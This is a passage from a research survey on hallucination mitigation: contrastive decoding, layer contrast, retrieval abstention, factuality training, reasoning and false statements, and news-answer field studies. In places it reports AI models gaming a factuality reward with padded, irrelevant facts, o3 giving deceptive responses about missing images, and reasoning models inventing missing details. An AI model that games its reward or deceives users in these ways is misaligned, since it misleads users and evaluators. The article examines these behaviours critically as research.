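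Yin and colleagues mainly used POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image, where the right answer is "Yes" half the time. On one POPE dataset, LLaVA-1.5 7B with greedy decoding answered "Yes" only 39% of the time. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which adds noise to the image, raised the share of "Yes" answers to 46% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another dataset, the model answered "Yes" 54% of the time, which was already too often. VCD raised this to 63%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

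Two sham methods, neither of which improves the model's use of the image, also pushed it toward "Yes" on the first dataset. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt gave an accuracy of 87.6%, and changing close decisions to "Yes" gave 89.6%, which is better than VCD.

Yin and colleagues attribute nearly all of VCD's gain under random sampling to the cut-off. That claim is slightly too strong for one of their three main comparisons on LLaVA-1.5 7B, where VCD gained 2.8 points and the cut-off alone gained 1.6. In the other two, the gains differed by at most 0.1 points.

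Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether VCD's correction targets hallucinated answers. They took the POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 7B had answered with "Yes" and ranked them by how strongly VCD pushed the answer away from "Yes". A useful correction would rank the hallucinated answers first. The ranking was no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.523 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.55, where guessing scores 0.5). VCD also pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further toward "Yes".

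Two other versions did better. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD), which adds a misleading instruction instead of noise, had an AUC of 0.639. Self-introspective decoding (SID), which keeps only the least informative parts of the image, had an AUC of 0.691. Bendre and colleagues dismiss both signals as too weak to be useful, because whether an answer was hallucinated explained less than 3% of the variation in the corrections. But when only 7% of the "Yes" answers are hallucinated, as here, an AUC of 0.69 would normally correspond to about 3% of the variation, so the low percentage adds little to what the AUC already shows. SID pushed both hallucinated and correct answers toward "Yes", but it pushed the correct ones about twice as far, so combining it with a constant push toward "No" might be useful.

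Adding the same constant to the "Yes" score on every question beat all three methods on POPE. It gave an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding. Bendre and colleagues searched for the best constant on the test questions, but a single number can't overfit much to 9,000 questions.

They also tested captions of 500 images with CHAIR, which compares the objects mentioned in a caption with a list of those in the image. CHAIR-S is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object, and CHAIR-I is the share of object mentions that are wrong. If a caption mentions a dog, a ball and a car, but the image has no car, it counts as one bad caption for CHAIR-S and one bad mention out of three for CHAIR-I. CHAIR recognizes only 80 types of object, so it misses other hallucinations. The table shows CHAIR-S, where lower is better.

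| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with VCD and cut-off | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with SID and cut-off | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with cut-off only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

A paper that compared SID only with ordinary sampling could report a gain of 5.6 points on LLaVA, but greedy decoding gains 7.4 points over the same baseline and needs only one run of the model. Adding a contrast to the cut-off made the result worse in five of the six comparisons. The exception was SID on LLaVA, which improved by 1.6 points, a difference that chance could easily produce with 500 captions.

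Random noise did at least as well as the contrastive corrections in VCD and SID. Bendre and colleagues replaced each correction with random numbers of similar average and spread, and kept the cut-off. On LLaVA, this swap lowered CHAIR-S from 57.2% to 51.4% for VCD and left it almost unchanged for SID (51.8% to 51.5%). The cut-off alone gives 53.4%, so the noise itself probably did little in either case.

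Another finding is that all three methods raised the scores of hallucinated objects more often than they lowered them, on every model. This is weaker than it sounds, because it does no harm if the scores of real objects rise more. On average, SID raised the scores of real objects more than those of hallucinated ones in all three models, while VCD did the reverse in all three.

### Versions that do help

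Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this difference directly in *CONCOR*. They showed models 2,000 images and asked which of five objects was present. For each question, they calculated how much more the correction raised the score of the real object than the scores of the absent ones, before any cut-off. In the cup and fork example, this margin is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B. AvisC, like SID, alters the model's internal representation of the image.

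| Method | Average margin | Accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 71.1% | – | – |
| VCD | −0.03 | 69.2% | 62 | 100 |
| ICD | +0.39 | 77.5% | 135 | 8 |
| SID | +1.28 | 81.5% | 288 | 81 |
| AvisC | +3.25 | 83.1% | 255 | 15 |

The gains for ICD, SID and AvisC are far too large to be chance. The experiment also covered three other models and a format with several right answers, for eight settings in total. SID and AvisC raised accuracy in all eight, ICD in four and VCD in none. On POPE, AvisC made the model answer "Yes" more often when the object was present (76.0%, up from 74.4%) and less often when it was absent (7.0%, down from 8.1%), so a general push toward "Yes" can't explain both changes.

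The accuracies in the table come from sampled answers, so greedy decoding is an important control here too. The formula multiplies the original scores by 1 + α, which can make a model sample its highest-scoring answer more often, and that alone would raise accuracy. This effect can't fully explain AvisC's results, because AvisC's correction favored the real object on 98% of questions, including most of those the model got wrong. It is a more plausible explanation for SID, whose correction favored the real object on 75% of questions, not much above the model's original accuracy.

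The case against VCD is therefore strong, but it doesn't extend to every contrastive decoding method. AvisC looks promising on questions with fixed options. A good next test would be to compare it with greedy decoding on captions, using models newer than LLaVA-1.5.

*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) tested four contrastive methods on eight open models that accept audio input. Audio-aware decoding, which contrasts the model's scores with and without the recording, lowered the overall hallucination rate on all eight. The rate fell from 74.8% to 56.0% of replies for MiMo-Audio and from 50.5% to 32.8% for Kimi-Audio, but only from 36.1% to 35.9% for Qwen2.5-Omni. An audio version of VCD had mixed results.

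The questions in this benchmark contain false premises or ask for details the model may not be able to know, and "I can't tell" counts as a good answer. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure whether a method also made a model decline questions it could answer.

### Fewer hallucinations, fewer objects

In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of side effect in image models. They applied six methods to LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, each with about 7 billion parameters. Two of the methods, VCD and M3ID, use contrastive decoding. AGLA and CAAC adjust the model's attention, and CEI and AFTER change its internal states.

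Each measure of hallucination was paired with a measure of informativeness. CHAIR was paired with object recall, the share of the objects in an image that the caption mentions. A second benchmark, AMBER, similarly pairs Hal, the share of replies that contain a hallucination, with Cover, the share of the image's listed objects that the reply mentions. A caption that says only "a room" would do very well on CHAIR-S and Hal but very badly on object recall and Cover.

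Hallucination and informativeness mostly rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.73 between CHAIR-S and recall and 0.70 between Hal and Cover. AFTER had the lowest hallucination rate on AMBER but covered fewer objects. VCD and M3ID produced longer descriptions with more real objects and more hallucinated ones.

These correlations are imprecise because each model provides only seven points, one for the baseline and one for each method. A correlation of 0.73 from seven points has a 95% interval of about −0.05 to 0.96.

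Two methods, CAAC and CEI, were exceptions on CHAIR because they reduced hallucination without losing recall. This is a real improvement, since a model that only became more cautious would mention fewer real objects. However, Fazli and a coauthor of the comparison had also developed both methods, so an independent test would be valuable. No method clearly both reduced hallucination and increased recall.

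Fazli and colleagues then used MMSTAR to test whether the methods affected broader abilities. Its questions can't be answered without the image, and they cover coarse and fine perception, two kinds of reasoning, science and technology, and mathematics. No method raised the average score on more than one of the three models. Fine perception declined most consistently, with only two of the 18 combinations of method and model gaining more than one point.

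Effects on individual subjects were sometimes large and inconsistent. On LLaVA-1.5, AGLA gained 6.4 points in mathematics and lost 10.4 in science and technology. On InstructBLIP, AFTER gained 7.2 points in coarse perception and lost 4.4 in mathematics. But MMSTAR has only 250 questions per subject. If the models with and without mitigation disagreed on 20% of them, the smallest reliably detectable change would be about 8 points, and these examples come from 108 subject-level changes. The general lack of improvement is better evidence than any individual figure.

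The models are small and fairly old, and newer ones may respond differently. Fazli and colleagues also kept each method's published settings, even on models nobody had tuned them for. Many people would use the methods this way, but the results may understate what careful tuning could achieve.

### Contrasting layers in text models

DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) applies a similar idea to text. It compares the model's final prediction with one from an earlier layer and favors tokens whose probability rose between the two. The reasoning is that factual knowledge enters mainly in the later layers. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, classifies contrasts between layers and contrasts between inputs as two branches of the same family.

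The original DoLa study reported large gains on TruthfulQA, but only for Llama 1 models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on ten models and found a scoring error. The original study had summed raw score differences across tokens without first converting them into probabilities, so an answer's length alone could raise or lower its score.

The table shows the probability the models assigned to the true answers on TruthfulQA and their accuracy on FACTOR, a test of choosing the factual continuation of a news text. Each cell gives the result without DoLa, then with it.

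| Model | TruthfulQA | FACTOR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1 7B, original scoring | 41% → 64% | 58% → 62% |
| Llama 1 7B, corrected scoring | 41% → 52% | 58% → 63% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43% → 44% | 72% → 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49% → 49% | 76% → 76% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37% → 52% | 51% → 48% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 63% → 46% | 82% → 82% |

The gain on Llama 1 is smaller with correct scoring but still substantial, so an independent team reproduced part of the original result. Most of the other models gained little or nothing. This is fairly strong evidence against DoLa as a general method, because Da Silva and colleagues tried different settings on each model and reported the most favorable results.

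Jiang and colleagues had more success with DoLa on Llama 2 7B, where the same TruthfulQA measure rose from 43% to 56%. Differences in scoring or settings could explain the gap between the two teams' results. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, DoLa also lowered accuracy on HellaSwag from 78% to 69%, which they would not have seen if they had tested only truthfulness.

Newer versions choose the earlier layer differently. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports gains at least as large as DoLa's on TruthfulQA and FACTOR. But in these tests the model scores answers written by someone else. The researchers leave freely written answers to future work, so the effect on answer length and coverage is unknown.

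The evidence on activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state while it runs, is less direct. Da Silva and colleagues tested two kinds of steering vector on up to 36 models and found widely varying results, with many models showing no improvement and some getting worse. This shows that steering often fails to transfer between models, but because the tasks were ones like producing antonyms or naming capitals, it doesn't show that steering fails to reduce hallucination. CEI and AFTER, which also change internal states, are more directly relevant to hallucination, and they had different effects on how much the image models described.

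### Retrieval with good, missing and misleading documents

Fan and colleagues found gains from retrieval in a web-search test, and Ganesh and colleagues found them in a Wikipedia test, so the benefit doesn't depend on one team's results. But neither experiment held the quality of the retrieved documents constant across questions.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on the same questions with different sets of five passages. In one set, every passage came from the sources that contain the answer. In another, all five were related to the question but lacked the answer. In a third, one passage gave a false answer and the other four gave none. For instance, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn named Anne Archer in her place.

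When the passages lacked the answer, models instructed to abstain if the passages were insufficient answered at most 3% of the questions. With a misleading passage, they answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 14% to 74% across models and datasets. Of these answers, 63% repeated the planted falsehood and 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason first made little difference.

One method added a second call to the model, so that it answered once with the passages and once from memory. The model abstained if the two answers conflicted and it was confident in the one from memory. This cut the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but it also withheld many correct answers when the passages were good. Another version used a separate program to check whether any passage contradicted the model's memory. It withheld fewer correct answers, but it couldn't catch a falsehood already in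 the model's memory.

The planted passages were artificial, and no other passage contradicted them, so 41.6% isn't an estimate of how often retrieval misleads models in practice. The models were also small. The study is most useful as a warning against testing abstention only with missing information, since the same instruction looks nearly perfect on one set of passages and poor on another.

### Training for factuality

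Some of the largest gains come from training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before writing long answers, and compared several ways of training it to do this on six datasets. An automatic grader checked the claims against web searches, much as SAFE does.

Fine-tuning taught the model to imitate the most accurate of ten answers to each question. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained it on pairs of answers, one more accurate than the other. Reinforcement learning instead scored new answers as the model produced them. The main version's reward combined the share of supported claims with a bonus when a language model rated the answer above the original model's. The table gives averages over the six datasets.

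| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, accuracy reward only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, main version | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

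The main version increased both the share and the number of supported claims on all six datasets, so the model didn't become more accurate by saying less. Unsupported claims fell from about 22 per answer to 11. A judge also preferred its answers to the original model's on five of the six datasets.

The comparison with DPO is less controlled because the DPO pairs rewarded accuracy but not relevance. Reinforcement learning with an accuracy reward alone was preferred 43.5% of the time. About two thirds of the main version's advantage over DPO in this column therefore comes from the relevance bonus, and the rest from the change of training method.

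Without that bonus, the model learned to score well with less useful answers. In an early experiment, it answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and then listing correct facts about immigration law. When the reward also increased with detail but not relevance, 74.5% of claims were supported and the number of supported claims rose to 38. However, the judge preferred these answers only 37% of the time.

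The team used different graders for training and the final test, which reduces the risk that the model had just learned one grader's quirks. But both graders work in much the same way, and no humans checked the results.

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two other small models with several rewards, including an adapted version of this one, keeping the questions and training procedure the same. They count an answer as fully supported only if it contains no unsupported sentence. They also score, from 0 to 1, how well it covers a checklist of key points for the question.

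This strict measure favors short answers, as in the 95% example above. The fifth column below estimates the effect of length by showing the share of fully supported answers each model would reach if training had changed the number of factual sentences but not the reliability of each one.

| Model | Reward | Factual sentences | Fully supported | Expected from length alone | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
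| Qwen3 4B | None | 16.0 | 21% | – | 0.46 |
| | Support only | 11.7 | 41% | 32% | 0.33 |
| | Adapted from Chen | 19.9 | 31% | 15% | 0.42 |
| | Support, coverage and relevance | 24.9 | 27% | 9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | None | 19.4 | 21% | – | 0.36 |
| | Support only | 8.6 | 51% | 50% | 0.16 |
| | Adapted from Chen | 8.9 | 50% | 48% | 0.22 |
| | Support, coverage and relevance | 17.8 | 38% | 23% | 0.46 |

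On the DeepSeek model, the first two rewards more than doubled the share of fully supported answers, but shorter answers could explain almost all of the increase. This estimate is rough because errors in the same answer aren't independent and the figures are averages over four benchmarks. On Qwen, both rewards did better than length alone would predict.

The second team reproduced the gain in support on both models, but avoided a loss of detail only on Qwen. The replication wasn't exact, because the original reward gave partial credit for the share of supported claims, while the adapted one gave no credit for support if a single sentence failed. That is a much stronger incentive to write less. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes how long-form answers tend to get shorter after training against hallucination. Some rewards encourage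 this directly, such as the one in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which penalizes excessive length and adds a bonus for general quality.

The reward that combined support, coverage and relevance had the best balance. Its gain in fully supported answers was smaller, but both models' answers covered more of the key points. The difference also appeared on tasks unlike the training questions. In creative writing, a judge preferred Qwen's work to a fixed comparison model's 21% of the time before training, 11% after training on support alone, and 29% after training on the combined reward. On CL-bench, a set of tasks graded by checklist, the DeepSeek model's score fell from 6.4% to 1.7% with support alone and rose to 9.5% with the combined reward.

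The CL-bench result is partly expected, since the combined reward also used checklists. Creative writing is a better test of side effects because it has little to do with either factual support or checklists. But the DeepSeek model improved there only from 4.6% to 5.8%, so most of the evidence that this reward improves other abilities comes from Qwen.

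## Experiments on whether better reasoning reduces false statements

The training experiments in the previous section rewarded models for factual support. Developers usually train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, by rewarding correct final answers to math or programming problems. If this training also reduced false statements, a better math score would be evidence of better factuality, and researchers could measure only one of the two.

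Better reasoning could reduce false statements because, while working through a question, a model can recall related facts, compare candidate answers, catch mistakes or detect that the question lacks necessary information. But more reasoning could also increase false statements by leading to longer answers, which contain more claims that could be wrong. Rewarding only correct answers also encourages guessing, just as right-or-wrong grading does, except that the reward acts on the model directly.

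The cleanest test runs one model at two reasoning settings. Comparing a model before and after reasoning training is also useful, although the training may change other behavior. Comparing two released models gives much weaker evidence because they differ in many other ways.

### OpenAI's o3 and its successors

The best-known result is a comparison of released models in OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, a safety report published with the models. Both hallucinated more than the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The last two columns below assume that OpenAI's hallucination rate is a share of all questions, as it is for SimpleQA.

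| Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Errors per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

OpenAI said o4-mini's result was due to its small size, which leaves it with less knowledge, and o3's to its making more claims overall, both right and wrong. The figures fit the explanation for o3, which answered 29 more questions per 100 than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. By these figures, o3 is the better model if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 70% of the benefit from a right one. The difference was smaller on SimpleQA, where o3 got 2 more right and 7 more wrong per 100 questions.

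*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) cites this card as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than models that don't reason. The card can't show that, because o1 is also a reasoning model.

Later models don't show a steady trend in either direction. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on prompts from LongFact and FActScore, with or without web browsing. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers fell only from 46% to 40%. The card's hallucination section doesn't report PersonQA results, so it is unclear whether the problem on that benchmark went away.

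OpenAI also compared reasoning models with faster ones on typical ChatGPT prompts in a chart from the same card, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The reasoning model o3 and the non-reasoning GPT-4o had almost the same share of wrong claims (12.7% and 12.9%). In the next generation, the share was 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking and 9.6% for the faster gpt-5-main.

Results for the 2026 releases are also mixed. Artificial Analysis found that wrong answers made up 92% of non-correct replies for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which was 4 points more accurate overall. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than Sol on conversations that users had flagged for errors. The gains were especially large at very low reasoning settings, so longer reasoning is unlikely to be the main cause. By contrast, Anthropic reports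 that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, much like o3 compared with o1.

### Questions that have no answer

Reasoning models ought to be good at noticing when a question leaves out information needed to answer it. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which include over 35,000 unanswerable questions. One is how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. Others have false premises, concern recent events or depend on personal opinion. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains.

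The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built on: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Recall was 24% lower on average after reasoning training. It also fell on math and science problems, although s1.1 had become more accurate on those that had answers. When a problem lacked necessary information, the models often made it up and then solved the problem.

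Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning raised accuracy, but abstention stayed flat on one set of math problems with missing information and fell on another. DeepSeek's model showed the same trend, while o1's results were mixed. This comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning, though no run turned reasoning off. The shorter limits also interrupted the model partway through, which may have made it more likely to abstain.

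Recall may have dropped partly because the models expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but not in their final responses. The benchmark counts caveats and partial answers as abstention, but the grader normally saw only the final response. When Kirichenko and colleagues also showed it the reasoning, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but the models still gave definite answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models have some internal recognition that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. Knowing that this recognition exists is useful to someone trying to fix the problem, but it doesn't help a user who reads only the answer.

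Another experiment followed Tülu 3, a family of open models, through successive stages of training. Abstention generally improved during the first two stages, except on questions with missing context. It then fell during the last stage, reinforcement learning on math and on instructions that a program can check. Each stage starts from the previous stage's model, so this experiment is better evidence about the effect of the reward than any comparison of o3 with o1.

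### What the reward teaches

Shi and colleagues tested this kind of reward on four small models. They trained each on about 40,000 competition problems, rewarding only correct answers, and told the models to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know. After training, all four refused fewer unanswerable questions. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the refusal rate on unanswerable math problems fell from 30% to 8%. The models weren't very good at refusing before training, so their refusal rates could fall only by a limited amount.

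In one problem, someone writes consecutive integers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The original version says the integers start at 1, which makes the erased number 7. With that detail removed, a model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37. Its arithmetic was correct, and 37 fits the remaining information, but so do other numbers.

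The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded refusals to answer them. Each cell below shows the result after standard training, then after the mixed training.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable math | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, five math tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 53% → 50% |
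| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49% → 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 34% → 32% |

This is strong evidence that the reward caused much of the problem, at least in the three larger models. Math accuracy fell by only 2 to 4 points on average. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, accuracy fell more, and Qwen2.5 7B lost about 10 points.

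Shi and colleagues also conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge, because the models refused to answer factual questions such as where all aliens are located. The experiment can't support this conclusion because its factual test contains only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would score 100%. A control set of ordinary factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, would show whether the model that refused 99% of the unanswerable questions still answers ordinary ones.

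OpenAI used a related approach for gpt-5-thinking, rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete tasks with broken tools or missing information. On questions about missing images, OpenAI classified 9% of the model's responses as deceptive, compared with 87% for o3. Recall on AbstentionBench rose only from 44% for o3 to 53% for gpt-5-thinking. The training had included requests with missing images, so the larger gain came on a test that closely resembled the training. The two models differ in many other ways, but the difference between the gains is a reason to test abstention on kinds of questions that the training didn't cover.

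A reward can also target the model's uncertainty about facts. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) had a model answer each training question ten times. They rewarded it for calling an answer "sure" if at least five of the ten agreed with it and "unsure" otherwise, and separately for being right. On three datasets not used in training, this balanced answering known questions and declining unknown ones better than any other method they tried. But coverage fell. After training, Llama 3 8B answered 62% of questions on TriviaQA and 22% on Natural Questions both correctly and confidently, compared with 68% and 37% answered correctly before training.

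Those models gave short answers without writing out their reasoning, so the experiment shows that rewards can teach abstention, but it doesn't show how reasoning affects abstention. The factuality rewards in the previous section did train models to reason, and they increased the share of supported claims. Together, these experiments suggest that the behavior rewarded in training matters at least as much as whether the model reasons.

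### Which errors more reasoning can fix

Reasoning should help most when a model knows the relevant facts but fails to use them. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit both, then adds a detail that rules one out. A simple version would ask whether a physicist who did not formulate special relativity was Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. Two separate questions, called probes, check whether the model knows the facts needed to answer.

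The researchers ran the same models at low and high reasoning settings, without web search. The table shows each model's error rate at the low setting, then at the high one. For DeepSeek, the low setting is its chat mode and the high setting is its reasoning mode.

| Model | All questions | Both probes right | At least one probe wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% → 6.2% | 19.0% → 2.6% | 39.7% → 28.9% |
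| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% → 10.6% | 34.5% → 6.0% | 41.3% → 27.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% → 10.3% | 7.9% → 6.3% | 34.5% → 37.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% → 3.2% | 2.0% → 2.6% | 19.0% → 27.3% |

For Claude and DeepSeek, more reasoning removed over 80% of the errors on questions where the model knew both facts, but only about 30% where it didn't. More reasoning also improved recall, raising the share of questions on which Claude got both probes right from 76% to 86%. GPT-5.2 improved only slightly. Gemini made 19 more errors, which could be chance. Its low error rates warrant some caution because Gemini helped write the questions.

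Including profiles of both scientists in the prompt worked even better, with six of the eight combinations of model and setting making no errors. DeepSeek's chat mode still made 99 errors, but its reasoning mode made none, which shows how reasoning can help once the facts are available.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to common associations in the training data that outweigh a detail in the prompt. For example, many models advise walking to a car wash 50 meters away even though the car has to get there too, presumably because people usually walk short distances. The researchers couldn't inspect the training data to confirm this. A simple preference for famous names doesn't explain the errors, since every model did better when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

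The test also has no option to abstain, so it can't show whether the extra reasoning would have helped Claude recognize when it lacked a fact or construct a more convincing guess. HalluHard, which lets models abstain, found no consistent benefit from more reasoning.

*PRISM*, which scores each type of error separately, gives less favorable results for reasoning training. Wu and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with a version fine-tuned on worked solutions to grade-school math problems. They calculate the error rate as 100 minus the score.

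| Type of error | Base model | After reasoning training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Math reasoning | 95% | 89% |
| Wrong knowledge | 43% | 67% |
| Missing knowledge | 12% | 30% |
| Instruction-following | 35% | 62% |

Only the first row suggests that the training worked, and these results are a poor guide to how frontier models behave. The training data covered one narrow kind of problem, and the model still failed nearly all of the math. Errors rose so much everywhere else that the fine-tuning may have damaged the model's general abilities.

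Among the 24 released models that Wu and colleagues tested, those that made more knowledge errors also tended to make more reasoning errors (a rank correlation of about 0.68, calculated from the published rates). This may only reflect that stronger models are better at most things, as may the correlations between benchmarks that Desai and colleagues found. GPT-5.1 is an exception, with fewer reasoning errors than GPT-4o (26% versus 30%) but more errors of the other three types.

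### Reporting the two separately

A gain in math accuracy can therefore come with more, fewer or about as many false statements, depending on the training and on which facts the model already knows. It also isn't good evidence of reasoning robustness. In the *Brittlebench* experiment with typos and missing words, step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but only slightly less sensitive to the changes. A drop in hallucination isn't good evidence of better reasoning either, since the image-model methods that reduced hallucination mostly failed to raise scores on MMSTAR.

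A paper that claims a method improves both factuality and reasoning needs to measure both at the same reasoning setting. Published scores often don't allow this. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings available to users and capability tests at maximum effort, so the two sets of scores describe different configurations of the model. The main GPT-5.6 card presents capabilities better, by plotting performance against reasoning effort. Adding wrong answers and abstentions to that plot would show whether the model makes the most things up at the same setting where it solves the most problems.

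## Evidence from real use

A mitigation method can do well on benchmarks and still make little difference to the people who use the model, because they ask questions unlike those in the benchmarks, leave out details and don't always check the answers. Researchers study real use by grading samples of answers from deployed systems, running trials in which people complete a task with a model's help, and collecting public records of errors. Very little of this work compares the same system with and without a mitigation method, so it is better evidence of how often deployed systems fail, and on what, than of which methods work.

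### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest field studies. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, such as how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. 271 journalists graded 2,709 responses without knowing which assistant had written them. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

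Overall, 45% of responses had at least one significant issue. This figure counts sourcing problems as well as inaccuracies, so it is not an error rate. Significant sourcing problems, including giving no source, affected 31% of responses, and significant inaccuracies, including misquotations, affected 20%.

The ranking of the assistants depends on which measure is used. Gemini had by far the worst overall result, with significant issues in 76% of its responses, mostly because 72% had poor sourcing. But counts in the study's appendix show that, excluding quotations, Gemini had the fewest significant factual errors, with 14% of its responses affected, compared with 16% for Perplexity, 18% for Copilot and 20% for ChatGPT. A method that only gave Gemini proper links could have greatly lowered its overall figure without correcting any factual errors.

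Each prompt in the test asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Few users would do this, and it may have caused some of the sourcing problems. On the other hand, broadcasters that normally block AI companies from reading their sites lifted the blocks for the test. The quality checks concentrated on issues that journalists had flagged, so they probably corrected more false alarms than missed errors.

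The BBC's own results were better than in a similar study it had run six months earlier. The share of responses with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a drop too large to be chance. Significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance (p is about 0.11). The second study included fewer questions about fast-moving stories, and it used free versions of three assistants that the first had tested in paid versions. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the improvement to any particular change in the models.

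The 45% figure is out of date for current assistants, although the EBU was still citing it in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) reports similar results from a Polish replication.

Newer systems did much better on a different kind of test. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories over two weeks in February 2026. Four scored above 90%, led by Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6%, but each question came with five answer options. In a one-day check without options, scores fell by 11–13% for the best systems and by 16–17% on average. Real users don't supply options, so the lower scores are a better guide to real use. Gemini 3 Flash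 also wrote the questions, which may have helped it slightly.

This result is compatible with the EBU's because the chatbots are newer and a multiple-choice question tests only one fact, whereas the journalists judged everything in the response.

Suzgun and colleagues also ran one of the few comparisons of a mitigation method on live questions. Accuracy was 89–97% with web search and 51–61% with it turned off. The questions were about events that happened after the models' training ended, so this mainly shows that search is necessary for recent news. The benefit for older facts could be much smaller.

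An error rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do with the alternative. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared AI tools with search engines, using 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Chatbots corrected the false story about three quarters of the time and left it unchallenged less often than search results did. A results page counted as a failure only if all its relevant links gave false information, so the comparison, if anything, favored the search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the results themselves.

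Microsoft's search engine stopped showing AI summaries for the failed queries after NPR shared them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. Anyone who repeated the test with the same questions would therefore overestimate how much these products had improved in general.

### Hospital tools

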